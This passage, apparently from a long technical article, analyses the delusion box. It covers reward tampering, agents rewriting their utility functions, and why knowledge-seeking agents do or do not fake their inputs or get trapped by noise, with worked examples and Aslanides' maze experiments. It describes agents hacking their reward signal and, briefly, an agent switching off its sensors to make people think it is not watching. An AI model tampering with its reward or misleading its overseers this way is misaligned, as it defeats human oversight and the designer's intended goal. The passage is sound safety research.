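The thresholds for the reward seeker and the goal seeker follow by simple algebra from the limits on each option's value, and the limit on prediction errors has a short proof. It is less certain that a learning agent will reach the required level of belief, because this depends on the agent exploring. Hibbard notes that exploration can raise P arbitrarily close to 1, at which point any reward seeker that earns less than the maximum would choose the box. He also observes that the arguments apply to any prior, so replacing AIXI's preference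 for short programs with other initial beliefs would not avoid the problem.

### Changing the signal, the device or the goal

Writers often describe the delusion box as a model of wireheading, a term that comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. They use the term for at least three kinds of tampering, and an agent may have reason to do one but not another.

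An agent can change the signal it receives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, then stops driving. The paper also describes a small grid world in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area and earns reward for the diamonds it sees there. The agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It collects the most reward by filling its view with them and walking to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds.

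An agent can instead change the device that produces the reward, usually a computer program. In another version of the grid world, two adjustable numbers determine how much a rock and a diamond are worth. The designer wants a rock to count as −1 and a diamond as +1, but the agent can change these values by stepping on certain tiles. It gets the most reward by setting both to +1 and pushing both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. The agent still sees the rocks where they really are, but the program now wrongly rewards it for moving them to the goal.

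The boundary between these cases depends on where the reward function is located. Everitt and colleagues treat the delusion box as tampering with the signal, because they imagine the box enclosing both the agent and the program that computes its reward. That fits Ring and Orseau's goal seeker, which applies its goal test to faked observations. But Ring and Orseau's reward seeker overwrites a reward the environment has already computed, and Everitt and colleagues count tampering with a reward program's output as tampering with the device.

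An agent might also change its own goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that sends its moves as text and finds a bug that lets it submit a command setting its utility to 1 in all circumstances. Whether it would send the command depends on how it evaluates the future. The paper proves that always choosing this modification is optimal for an agent that scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. If the agent instead scores the whole future by its present utility function, and foresees how the change would affect its play, it will expect to win fewer games and will leave its goal alone.

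An agent can use the delusion box without changing its goal. Ring and Orseau's reward seeker still seeks a high number in the reward part of its observation. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, their proof that an agent will preserve its goal doesn't rule this out. A chess agent that leaves its utility function unchanged may still alter the chess program so that it reports a high reward after a loss.

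## Why does a knowledge-seeking agent decline to fake its inputs?

A knowledge-seeking agent can program the delusion box as easily as any other agent. Ring and Orseau argue that it won't keep doing so, because it can't learn anything about the inner environment from observations it writes itself. Their formal claim, Statement 4, is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box".

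### What Statement 4 covers

The "optimal" agent is the informed one, which already knows that there is a box and how the inner environment will respond to every action. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent, which relies only on the mixture, to behave similarly, but they don't prove it.

This expectation is reasonable because Orseau proved that Square-KSA is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. But the theorem compares the values of policies only in the limit. A learning agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal after using the box any finite number of times, and could keep choosing the box whenever its value exactly equals that of the alternative.

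The word "consistently" restricts the claim further, since it allows occasional use. Ring and Orseau are less careful when they sum up. They write in their discussion that the learning agent will avoid "constant use" of the box, and in their conclusion, without qualification, that the knowledge-seeking agent "will not deceive itself by using the delusion box". Hibbard keeps the word "consistently" in his book and adds two conditions. The box's programs must be unable to produce random observations (randomness is a separate problem for the 2011 agent), and the agent must be unable to predict the environment. Even then, he says only that the agent "may choose" observations from the environment over its own.

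### The argument by elimination

Ring and Orseau describe their argument as essentially the reverse of the one for the prediction seeker. It has five steps:

1. The agent's utility rises as its history rules out more of the prior weight.
2. Output that the agent wrote itself can rule out environments without a box, but none of the remaining environments with one.
3. The true environment is only one of many that contain a box, so a good deal of weight is left to rule out.
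4. Observations of the inner environment can rule out some of that weight.
5. The agent doesn't receive those observations while the box is replacing them.

So the agent does better by looking at the inner environment.

Suppose, for example, that the inner environment holds a code of three binary digits. Each of the eight possible codes could occur in a world with or without a box, which makes 16 equally likely environments. At each step the agent can read one digit of the code or send a program that prints a star. If there is no box, sending the program returns a blank.

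The agent has four steps. If it prints a star every time, the first star rules out the eight environments without a box and the other three rule out nothing, so half the weight survives. If it reads all three digits and then rereads one, 1/8 survives. If it reads the three digits and prints one star, only the true environment survives, with weight 1/16. The best plan therefore uses the box exactly once. The same is true for the informed agent, which already knows that the box exists, because its utility counts what an observer who started from the prior would have ruled out.

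Step 2 holds only for programs that ignore the inner observation, such as one that prints a star. The box can also run the identity function, or a program that turns every picture upside down. The output of either depends on the inner environment and can rule out environments that contain a box. Ring and Orseau's argument therefore covers agents that replace their observations, but not agents that only edit them.

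The horizon function creates another difficulty because its target, m steps ahead, moves forward at every step. Suppose m is 10 and the agent has already established that the box exists, so only the three digits remain. It can print another star now and still read all three digits in time, so printing a star and reading a digit have the same value. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties by a fixed (lexicographic) ordering of the actions. If printing a star comes before reading a digit in that ordering, the agent prints a star and faces the same tie at the next step, so it never reads the code, although it plans to at every step.

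Statement 4 is false in this small world for both the informed agent and the learning one. Exact ties should be rarer under the universal prior, where a look at the inner environment will usually rule out more than another star would. A fixed lifetime, which Leike and Hutter use to define the later agents, removes the problem more reliably, because the agent eventually runs out of time to postpone the look.

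### Why a message to oneself is not evidence

Orseau put the argument more plainly in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. He says that an agent cannot fake knowledge by manipulating its environment, as it can with reward. The agent cannot introduce new knowledge because "it already knows what it would introduce, so it's not new knowledge".

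Bayes' rule shows why the agent learns nothing from an input it has faked. Suppose the agent is sure there is a box and programs it to print "the code is 101". Every remaining candidate environment predicts that message with probability 1, so the mixture does too. The rule multiplies each candidate's weight by 1 and divides it by 1, so the agent's beliefs don't change. A human who found the message might believe it, but the agent's history contains its actions as well as its observations, and the program that printed the message is part of an action.

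The reward seeker's utility depends only on the number it receives, so it makes no difference that the agent also knows it wrote that number itself. The knowledge seeker's utility depends on how probable the observation was, given the agent's actions. An observation that the agent fully arranged has a probability of 1 and therefore provides no utility.

Orseau's explanation assumes the agent can work out what its own program will print, which an agent with limited computing power sometimes cannot do. It also assumes the agent's record of its actions is intact. An agent that lost the record of having sent the program could mistake its own message for evidence. In the interview, Orseau describes work with Ring on environments that can rewrite an agent's memory of its history, and says such changes seem difficult in general for the agent to notice.

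Orseau also warns against defining knowledge as an agent's ability to predict all its possible futures. An agent with that aim could succeed by jumping into a trap where every action produces the same observation. In the code example, an agent that entered the trap before reading any digits would predict every later observation perfectly and still have 3 bits of uncertainty about the code. Orseau calls this a possible kind of self-delusion, and says that a knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to such actions. Its utility comes from what it learns from its observations, and it learns nothing from observations that never vary.

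### Altering an observation cannot add information

The argument by elimination doesn't cover the many programs that alter an observation without replacing it completely. A tighter argument covers them all for the information-seeking agent, KL-KSA. The agent could do anything after seeing the original observation that it could do after seeing an altered version, because it can compute the alteration itself. The box therefore never increases what the agent can learn about the inner environment.

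This argument applies a textbook theorem, the data-processing inequality, to Ring and Orseau's *delusion box*. Ring and Orseau don't argue this way, and the argument does not seem to have been published in this form. The closest source is the Alignment Forum's page on the delusion box, which describes an agent that sabotages its own information source and so can learn less about its environment from its inputs.

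One observation is enough to show how it works. The agent considers two inner environments, A and B, equally likely. A gauge shows 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in A and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in B. A reading of 1 therefore favours A by six to one, a 3 favours B by six to one, and a 2 favours neither. If the agent is sure that it has a working box, it can compare programs by applying the information gain formula to their output:

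| Program for the box | Entropy of the output | Information about A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the reading alone | 1.58 bits | 0.286 bits |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.286 bits |
| Show 2 when the gauge reads 3 | 0.93 bits | 0.214 bits |
| Show 1 when the gauge reads 3 | 0.88 bits | 0 bits |
| Always show 2 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Showing 2 in place of 3 combines a reading that strongly favours B with one that favours neither. When the agent sees a 2, its belief in A falls only to about 0.31, whereas with the original readings it would have either stayed at 0.5 or fallen to 0.14. Showing 1 in place of 3 is worse, because 1 favours A as strongly as 3 favours B. The output still varies unpredictably, but it has the same probabilities in A and B and so carries no information about which is true.

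No program does better than leaving the reading alone. To prove this in general, write E for the unknown inner environment, X for the original observation and Y for the output d(X). I(E; X) is the mutual information between E and X, which is the expected information gain from seeing X. The chain rule gives two ways of counting what X and Y together reveal about E:

I(E; X, Y) = I(E; X) + I(E; Y | X)

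I(E; X, Y) = I(E; Y) + I(E; X | Y)

The term I(E; Y | X) is what Y would add for someone who already knows X. It is zero, because anyone who knows X and the program can compute Y. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(E; Y) = I(E; X) − I(E; X | Y)

The altered observation cannot give the agent more information than the original. The loss equals the information the agent would still gain by seeing the original after the altered version, and this is a mutual information, which is never negative. For the program that shows 2 in place of 3, the loss is about 0.072 bits.

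Altering an observation now would not help an agent run better experiments later, even if it plans ahead. For any plan that uses the box, there is a second plan that leaves the box alone. At each step of the second plan, the agent computes what the box would have shown, simulating any randomness in the box's program, and then takes the inner action that the first plan would have taken in response. The box's program doesn't affect the inner environment, which therefore behaves identically under both plans. By the end, the agent following the second plan has all the original observations and can reconstruct everything the first plan would have shown it. It has learned at least as much about the inner environment, so no plan that uses the box can beat the best plan that doesn't.

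This argument applies to the learning agent whatever its current beliefs about the inner environment, and it does not depend on an informed counterpart. It also partly covers Shannon-KSA. A deterministic program can merge outcomes but not split them, so it cannot raise the entropy of an observation, as the middle column of the table illustrates. A program that adds random symbols can raise the entropy, so an entropy-seeking agent has an incentive to use one.

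Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. For an agent using the delusion box, one such action is leaving the box alone. If the agent blinded itself forever while still unsure what the inner environment would show it, it could never learn to predict the result of that action. Where the theorem applies, it therefore rules out permanent blindness of this kind, but not a long period of it.

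### When the agent would use the box anyway

The data-processing argument concerns only what the agent can learn about the inner environment, but the agent can also learn about the box, which is part of its world. Hibbard remarks that people who avoid self-delusion may still experiment with a box to learn how it works, and a knowledge-seeking agent has good reason to do the same. If it assigns probability 1/2 to there being a box, a single conclusive test gives it 1 bit of information.

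Further tests may be worthwhile if the box could be unreliable. Suppose each attempt to use it either works or returns a blank, and the agent initially considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. KL-KSA then expects to gain 0.28 bits of information from the first attempt. After ten successes and no failures, it expects to gain 0.05 bits from the next attempt, and after a hundred successes and no failures, 0.006 bits.

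At first, reading the gauge is worth 0.286 bits and trying the box is worth 0.279, so an agent that looks one step ahead will read the gauge. If it sees a 1 or a 3, a second reading will be worth only about 0.15 bits, and it will try the box next. As either source becomes familiar, the other becomes relatively more attractive, so the agent may return to the box several times before it loses interest. Orseau describes similar behaviour in the interview, saying that the 2013 agent would apparently not stay too long with one source and might explore elsewhere before coming back to it.

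The agent also has no reason to avoid a program that it can undo. Swapping readings 1 and 3 loses no information, because the agent knows about the swap and can reverse it. Of the 27 deterministic programs that turn one of three readings into one of three readings, six only rearrange the readings and yield 0.286 bits each, twelve yield 0.214 bits each, and nine yield none. The agent will choose one of the best six, but its utility gives it no reason to prefer the one that leaves the readings unchanged, so it might see rearranged readings for its whole life. If this counts as using the box, a knowledge-seeking agent may use it consistently after all, though without deceiving itself.

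When KL-KSA has nothing left to learn, it assigns zero value to every action and is indifferent between the box and anything else. Hibbard excludes this case by requiring that the agent be unable to predict the environment. How often the case arises depends on the agent's candidates. If the only question is whether A or B is true, the agent will become practically certain after a few dozen readings of the gauge. With a much broader class of candidates, complete certainty may be impossible. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no observation made before Tuesday can rule out. The agent would miss any such change if it blinded itself, so it always has some reason to keep watching.

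But that reason can become very weak, because an agent whose prior has finite entropy must eventually expect to learn very little from each observation. Ring and Orseau write that the agent is interested in every part of its environment, "especially the inner, more complex environment". That description fits a complex environment that the agent has not yet understood. If the inner environment were simple and the box complicated, the agent would find the box more interesting.

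### When tampering teaches the agent more

The data-processing argument assumes that the inner environment cannot read the box's program. Suppose that an animal leaves its burrow only while the agent's camera is blank, and that its tracks show which of two equally likely species it belongs to. The agent gains 1 bit if it blanks the camera for one step and then looks at the tracks, but learns nothing about the species if it never blanks the camera. Imagining a blank picture would not work, because the animal responds to the camera's real setting.

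People and other agents can also react to what an agent sees. The classic theorem that free information never harms a decision-maker applies to someone acting alone. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that in games with competing interests, making something common knowledge can leave every player worse off. The paper also shows that an optimal AI assistant must sometimes interfere with the observations of the human it is helping. A knowledge-seeking agent might learn more from people who believe it isn't watching. If it can convince them only by switching off its own sensors for a time, it has a reason to do so.

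The argument also fails if the box gives the agent access to data it could not otherwise obtain. Ring and Orseau's box initially hides nothing, but real sensors often discard some of their input. Suppose the gauge's factory software shows a 2 whenever the true reading is 3. The agent then gets 0.214 bits from its first reading, and could get 0.286 by reprogramming the software to show the true value. A program that also reported the reading of a second instrument might provide even more information. In the proof, Y would then depend on something other than X, so I(E; Y | X) could be greater than zero.

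In these cases the agent tampers with its inputs because doing so makes them more informative. A designer who wants the agent to leave its sensors alone cannot rely on its desire for knowledge, because the agent judges a change to a sensor only by what it expects to learn as a result.

### Does the agent mind being deceived?

The argument by elimination and the data-processing argument both show that an agent gains nothing by faking its inputs. Neither shows that the agent is averse to false beliefs, and its utility function does not penalize them. KL-KSA's utility measures how far its beliefs have moved from the prior, and false beliefs can be just as far from the prior as true ones.

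Suppose that B is true, but an outsider has rigged the gauge so that it always shows 1. The agent has given no weight to this possibility. After one reading, its belief in A rises from 0.5 to 0.86 and its beliefs have moved by 0.41 bits, as much as if A had been true and the reading genuine. After three readings, it has gained 0.96 bits out of a possible 1 and is more than 99.5% sure of A, which is false.

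A knowledge-seeking agent expects to learn from its observations because, judged by its own beliefs, they lead it towards the truth on average. It cannot deceive itself by tampering with a gauge, because it would know what it had done. The resistance to self-delusion that Ring and Orseau describe comes from this knowledge, so it does not protect the agent from a deception that someone else arranges and the agent doesn't suspect.

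If the agent does suspect an outsider, it may look for a way around the rigged gauge, since the true reading would tell it more about A and B. Or it may keep watching the false readings to learn how the outsider chooses them. An agent that disliked being deceived would try to get away from the false readings however much it could learn from them. The knowledge-seeking agent instead compares how many bits it expects to learn from each source. If it expects only another 0.001 bits from the inner environment, it will permanently give up observing that environment to gain 0.002 bits elsewhere.

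## Can noise pass for knowledge?

The 2011 knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from a message it wrote itself, but it does gain from randomness. If its environment contains a rich enough source of noise, the agent prefers the noise to anything it could learn from. Orseau conceded in his 2013 interview with MIRI that the agent works only in deterministic environments, and that elsewhere it may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". He added that one could well call this self-delusion.

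### Why static is so attractive

The agent in front of the television is calculating correctly. Square-KSA, the 2011 agent, values a history by how much of the prior weight it rules out. It considers only deterministic programs, each of which would print a fixed series of symbols on the screen. Suppose the screen shows one of eight symbols at random at every step. Whichever symbol appears, about 7/8 of the remaining weight belongs to programs that would have printed a different one, and the agent eliminates them.

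In a deterministic world, this run of eliminations has to slow down, because one of the programs is true and the agent eventually predicts its output. If the screen is truly random, no program on the agent's list is true, and the agent discards 7/8 of what remains at each step without getting closer to a correct one. After a hundred symbols, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than 300 bits that reproduces what it has seen. Ring and Orseau described their agent as maximising the Kolmogorov complexity of what it knows. Random strings have no short program, so by that measure an agent watching a random screen is doing as well as it can.

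A screen of static that shows every possible observation with equal probability gives Shannon-KSA the highest possible score at every step, whatever the agent's prior and however far ahead it plans. No source of real knowledge can score higher. With n possible observations, the entropy of one is at most log₂ n bits, and it reaches that limit only when all n are equally likely. The same holds for Square-KSA, because the sum of the squared probabilities is smallest when they are equal. Anything the agent comes to understand loses value as it becomes more predictable, but static keeps its value because the agent cannot learn to predict it.

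Weaker noise is less harmful. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is worth 0.47 bits per toss to Shannon-KSA. If the agent could also run experiments worth 1 bit each, it would turn to the coin only when they ran out. Aslanides specifies that to trap an entropy-seeking agent, a noise source must be rich enough. Each symbol must be so improbable that the agent expects more value from watching the source than from exploring.

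### Static from the delusion box

A random source inside the delusion box lets the agent delude itself in Ring and Orseau's original sense, so Hibbard added the condition that the box's programs must be unable to generate random observations. Orseau explained that an agent can't fake knowledge because it already knows what it would introduce. However, if the program rolls a die, the agent knows the program but not the result, so the result is new to it even though it reveals nothing about the inner environment.

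In the earlier example of the gauge, which shows 1, 2 or 3 with different probabilities in environments A and B, the first reading has an entropy of 1.581 bits. A program that ignores the gauge and shows each number with probability 1/3 produces 1.585 bits, so Shannon-KSA prefers the random program from the start, though only by 0.004 bits. If the agent learned that A was true, the reading's entropy would be only 1.30 bits and the gap would widen to 0.29 bits. Like the goal seeker and the prediction seeker, the agent ends up choosing a program that permanently blinds it to the inner environment.

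The agent blinds itself only because an observation can't hold both the gauge reading and the noise. If each observation had room for a reading and an additional symbol, the agent would keep the reading and fill the extra space with one of eight random symbols, for a total of 4.58 bits. The noise also has to be truly random. The output of a program that computes the digits of π looks random to a person, but an agent with unlimited computing power works out every digit in advance and gains nothing from seeing it.

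### An instrument that is sometimes wrong

KL-KSA, the information-seeking agent introduced in 2013, scores an observation by its entropy minus the entropy that would remain if the agent already knew which environment it was in. Static therefore scores zero. Most instruments are partly informative and partly noisy, so their observations still score above zero.

Suppose an agent uses a noisy probe to distinguish two equally likely environments, A and B. The probe returns 0 with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and otherwise returns 1. Before the first reading, the agent considers 0 and 1 equally likely, so the reading has an entropy of 1 bit. An agent that knew the environment would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the reading. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the information the agent expects to gain about which environment it is in.

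After that reading, the agent assigns 0.9 to the environment it favours. It expects the second reading to agree with the first with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which gives an entropy of 0.68 bits. Subtracting the same 0.47 bits leaves 0.21. What happens next depends on whether the two readings agree:

| Reading | Belief in the favoured environment beforehand | Entropy of the reading | Expected information |
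|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.68 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Third, if the first two agreed | 0.988 | 0.50 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Third, if they disagreed | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

Two readings that disagree cancel out, so the agent expects to learn as much from the next reading as it did from the first. On average, the third reading provides 0.12 bits. The expected information from each further reading keeps falling towards zero, because the agent started with only 1 bit of uncertainty and all the readings together cannot provide more than that.

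The entropy does not fall to zero with it. A hundred readings have a total entropy of about 47.9 bits, of which just under 1 bit concerns A and B and 46.9 bits come from the probe's errors. Shannon-KSA counts all 47.9 bits, so it has a reason to keep taking readings long after it knows the answer. KL-KSA counts only the part that concerns A and B.

Noise still reduces how much the information-seeking agent learns, because it hides the evidence. A probe that is right 60% of the time yields only 0.03 bits on the first reading, about an eighteenth of what the better probe yields. KL-KSA would therefore make some effort to reach the more accurate instrument, while Shannon-KSA would value the two equally at first, since the first reading from either has an entropy of 1 bit.

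Information gain also handles the chance that no observation arrives. In Leike and Hutter's example of an unnormalised mixture, Shannon-KSA prefers the uninformative action because it counts the possible end of the environment as entropy. The informative action returns a symbol only one time in ten, but that symbol identifies the true environment, so the expected information gain is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 bits. The other action returns the same symbol with the same probability in both environments, so its gain is zero. KL-KSA therefore chooses correctly even with the unnormalised mixture. Leike and Hutter's remedy, rescaling the probabilities, corrects Shannon-KSA's choice in this example but would not help it with a detuned television, whose symbol probabilities already sum to 1.

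### Chance has to be among the hypotheses

Replacing entropy with information gain would not have been enough to fix the 2011 agent, because the two are equal when every candidate environment is deterministic. In a random world, an information-seeking agent with only deterministic candidates would watch the noisy television as much as Shannon-KSA does.

Two agents are about to see one of eight symbols. The first has a single candidate environment, in which a fair eight-sided die determines the symbol. The second has eight equally likely candidates, one for each symbol, and each candidate always prints its symbol. Both agents expect each symbol with probability 1/8, but the observation is worth 0 bits to the first agent and 3 bits to the second, because only the second can learn from it which environment it is in.

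A universal agent can divide up the possibilities in either way. Leike and Hutter note that Solomonoff's prior can be written as a sum over programs or, equivalently, as a mixture of probabilistic environments. The choice makes no difference for pure prediction, but it matters for an agent that seeks information, because only the mixture includes candidates in which the static is random. Aslanides writes that knowledge is an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior". That qualification is important because static can be worth nothing or 3 bits a step, depending on the choice of candidates.

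Even an agent that allows for chance cannot tell from its observations alone whether it is seeing random noise or reading a long list of arbitrary facts. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to pure chance and 1/2 to the theory that someone wrote down the first symbols in advance, with every possible list equally likely, and that the symbols after the list are random. It gives such a list probability 1/k of being at least k symbols long. Both theories predict every new symbol with probability 1/8, so no observation ever favours one over the other.

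A symbol is informative only if it comes from the list. The agent assigns probability 1/(2k) to the list existing and reaching the kth symbol, so it expects 3/(2k) bits from that symbol. This is 1.5 bits for the first symbol, 0.15 for the tenth and 0.015 for the hundredth. The expected gain falls because the agent considers very long lists improbable, and how fast it falls depends entirely on the prior. Over a thousand symbols the agent expects to gain about 11 bits, compared with 3,000 for Shannon-KSA. An information-seeking agent may therefore watch a detuned television for a while to find out whether it contains any information, then leave as soon as it expects to learn more from another source.

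The total in this example grows without limit because the agent's prior over lists has infinite entropy, but it grows only logarithmically with the number of symbols.

### What the 2013 agent learns

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter focus on the class of all computable stochastic environments and show that KL-KSA does not mistake noise for information. They also show that it learns the true environment, meaning that its predictions become accurate even for actions it never tries. They report that the agent behaved as they expected in various toy experiments.

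The result about untaken actions addresses Orseau's complaint about AIXI. In the earlier example, AIXI played "up" forever for a reward of 1/2 because it gave only a 0.08 probability to "down" unlocking something better. KL-KSA would play "down" immediately, because that would resolve its 0.40 bits of uncertainty about what "down" does, and it would learn nothing from playing "up".

The information gain formula shows why an agent that seeks information should come to predict actions it never takes. The gain from an action is an average, weighted by the agent's beliefs, of how far each candidate's prediction diverges from the mixture's. None of these divergences is negative, so the true environment's share of the average cannot exceed the whole:

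w(μ) · D ≤ IG

Here μ is the true environment, w(μ) is the weight the agent currently gives it, and D is the divergence between μ's prediction for the action and the mixture's. Suppose that no available action has an expected information gain above 0.01 bits and that w(μ) is 1/2. Then D is at most 0.02 bits for every available action. By Pinsker's inequality, which uses divergence to bound differences in probability, the agent's probability for any result is within about 0.08 of the true one. The agent looks for the action with the largest expected gain, so when that gain is small, it can predict the results of all the available actions reasonably well.

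AIXI offers no comparable assurance, because a mistaken belief about an action can be enough to make its expected reward low. An entropy-seeking agent in a noisy world doesn't offer it either, because watching static doesn't change its beliefs about any other action.

This reasoning assumes that the true environment is among the candidates, that the expected gains dwindle, and that the horizon doesn't let the agent put off an informative action forever, as the 2011 agent's moving target could. Even then, the agent can learn to predict without identifying the true environment, because two candidates that agree about everything it could still observe may both keep their weight. By its own standard, the agent loses nothing if it never finds out which is true.

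Later accounts differ on whether KL-KSA is also asymptotically optimal in noisy worlds. Leike and Hutter say that both entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments, and they give the result on untaken actions only for the information-seeking agent. Aslanides cites Orseau's 2014 article for a theorem that KL-KSA is asymptotically optimal in general environments. Leike and Hutter's narrower statement is safer to rely on. The claim that KL-KSA ignores known noise doesn't depend on either account, because it follows directly from the formula.

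### Testing the agents in a maze

Aslanides compared all three agents in AIXIjs, his software demonstration. He believed these were the first experiments to compare agents of this kind in non-trivial settings. The agents moved through a maze on a ten-by-ten grid, and at each step an agent could sense which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward with probability 0.75 whenever the agent was on it. The tile differed from an empty one only in this reward.

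In one test, Aslanides placed a noise source next to the agents' starting position. It produced random observations from a set large enough that each was less probable than anything the agents expected to find elsewhere. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA stopped exploring and watched it, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored the maze normally. The test illustrates the theory, but Aslanides built the source to trap the entropy-seeking agents, so the result doesn't indicate how often such traps would occur in environments not designed to contain them.

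In a second test, the dispenser was the only source of noise. Aslanides ran each agent 50 times for 200 steps and recorded the percentage of reachable tiles it visited. He gave the agents one of two sets of beliefs, because they could not consider every possible maze. Aslanides and colleagues calculate that even a grid of six by six tiles, with only two kinds of tile, has about 70 billion possible layouts. In one version, the agents knew the maze and were uncertain only about where the dispenser was. In the other, they were uncertain about every tile separately. The results, with one standard deviation, were:

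| Agent | Only the dispenser's location unknown | Every tile unknown |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.93 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

When only the dispenser's location was unknown, an agent that found it had nothing left to learn. The entropy-seeking agents then stayed on the dispenser, whose unpredictable payouts Shannon-KSA valued at 0.81 bits per step. KL-KSA valued every action at zero and wandered, because the software breaks ties at random. Aslanides attributes at least part of KL-KSA's higher score to this wandering. The difference in this column is poor evidence that KL-KSA learns more, since all three agents had learned everything by the time they reached the dispenser. The difference is also only about twice its standard error.

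The other column is a better test, because an agent could always learn something from an unvisited tile. Before visiting a tile, an agent assigned a probability of 1/2 to its being a dispenser. This fell to 1/3 after one visit without a reward and to 1/10 after eight. KL-KSA therefore had a reason to keep moving to new tiles even after it had found the dispenser, and it had visited over 90% of the maze by step 100. The entropy-seeking agents were also attracted to unvisited tiles, but they left more of the maze unexplored.

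The gap between Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA probably reflects the planning software more than the agents' goals. The software estimates a plan's value by simulating possible futures, and it has to scale utilities by their maximum. Shannon-KSA's utility is unbounded, so Aslanides had to choose a maximum. If it is too low, the agent chases ever less likely events, and if it is too high, the scaled utilities become so small that the agent plans badly. An exact planner would not chase rare events this way, because a possible payout with probability 0.1 contributes 0.33 bits to the entropy of an observation, while one with probability 0.01 contributes only 0.07 bits.

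Another result casts some doubt on the software. Because the dispenser was the only source of both noise and reward, Aslanides also measured how much reward the agents collected when they knew the maze. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA, which don't seek reward, collected more on average than a reward-seeking agent with the same beliefs, discounting and planning budget. In theory, the reward seeker should do at least as well as any other agent with its beliefs. Aslanides considered whether the planner finds noise more easily than reward, but giving the reward seeker more than three times as many simulations produced a similar result. He also thought a bug was unlikely, since the agents differed by a single line of code, and left the anomaly unexplained. All the agents in the table used the same planner, so the exact sizes of their differences are less reliable than the contrast in the test with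 the noise source, where the entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring.

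## Does the resistance survive when the agent has limited computing and memory?

The agents described so far can run every program to its end and remember everything they have seen, but a real agent can do neither. A program can approximate a knowledge-seeking agent in a weak sense, but the proof does not cover what the program does if it has to act before its calculation has settled.

### What a program can compute

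In 2015, Leike and Hutter extended a result from *On the Computability of AIXI* to knowledge-seeking agents. They showed that nearly optimal policies, whose value is within ε of the best possible, are limit computable for both entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents with a finite lifetime. This means a program can keep revising its guess at the next action until it settles on a right one, though there may be no sign that it has settled.

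The agent makes these guesses by running all programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time. Whenever a program finishes printing the observations seen so far, the agent adds that program's weight to a running total. This total only rises, and it approaches the mixture's probability for the history, but the agent never knows how much weight is left to add. To predict the next observation, the agent divides one such total by another. This ratio can move up and down for a long time before it settles, and so can the sums and logarithms that make up the agent's utility.

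To choose an action, the agent compares these estimates. The estimate for a truly better action eventually stays ahead, but the estimates for two exactly equal actions can overtake each other forever. With the margin ε, the agent switches only for a clear improvement, so it switches a finite number of times. For exactly optimal policies, Leike and Hutter's procedure needs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. It must determine whether a program ever halts, even if that program can itself consult a simpler halting oracle. They proved that such an oracle is enough and expect that nothing weaker would do, but they list the question as open.

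The result also depends on the finite lifetime. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that with an infinite, discounted horizon the known bounds are one level worse, so even the procedure for finding nearly optimal policies needs an oracle. The proof for reward seekers relies on their value only rising as the horizon lengthens, whereas entropy and information gain can also fall.

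None of this constrains what the agent does after a fixed amount of computing. Suppose an agent has three programs left on its list and can either look at the inner environment or test the delusion box. Two of the programs, each with weight 1/4, quickly predict that a look will show 0. The other, with weight 1/2, predicts 1 but takes a billion steps to print it. Until then, the only predictions available are identical, so looking seems to be worth nothing, while testing the box seems to be worth 0.3 bits. An agent that must act after a million steps therefore uses the box, although waiting for the slow program would show that looking is worth 1 bit. At a million steps, the agent cannot tell the slow program from one that will never print anything, and for any deadline there is a program too slow to meet it.

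The margin ε creates a second gap, because once the agent expects to learn less than ε bits in the rest of its life, every policy is nearly optimal, including one that blinds it permanently. Leike points out that the result still holds if ε shrinks over time at any computable rate, which would narrow this gap.

Limited agents also differ from the ideal in what they can foresee, which environments they can consider, what they remember and how far ahead they plan. Of these problems, only memory alteration has a published analysis specific to knowledge seekers. The rest of the argument below applies work on other agents, or on information theory, to the delusion box. Its numerical examples are illustrations, not published results.

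### Programs whose output the agent cannot foresee

Orseau's explanation to MIRI, that an agent already knows whatever it would introduce, fails when a limited agent knows a program but not its output. The agent could, for example, tell the box to print the digits of π from the trillionth place onwards. If the box computes them faster than the agent can, the agent will give each possible value of the next digit a probability of about 1/10.

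Each digit is then worth log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, to an entropy seeker, compared with 1.58 bits for the first reading of the three-valued gauge. The agent prefers the digits and never runs out of them. Hibbard's proposed ban on random programs doesn't help, because this program is deterministic.

An information seeker's response again depends on its candidates. It expects to learn nothing from a digit if it treats each digit as random, and 3.32 bits if it has a separate candidate for each value. The second description is closer to the truth because the digits of π are fixed, so an agent that sees them does learn something. However, it learns arithmetic and still cannot see the inner environment.

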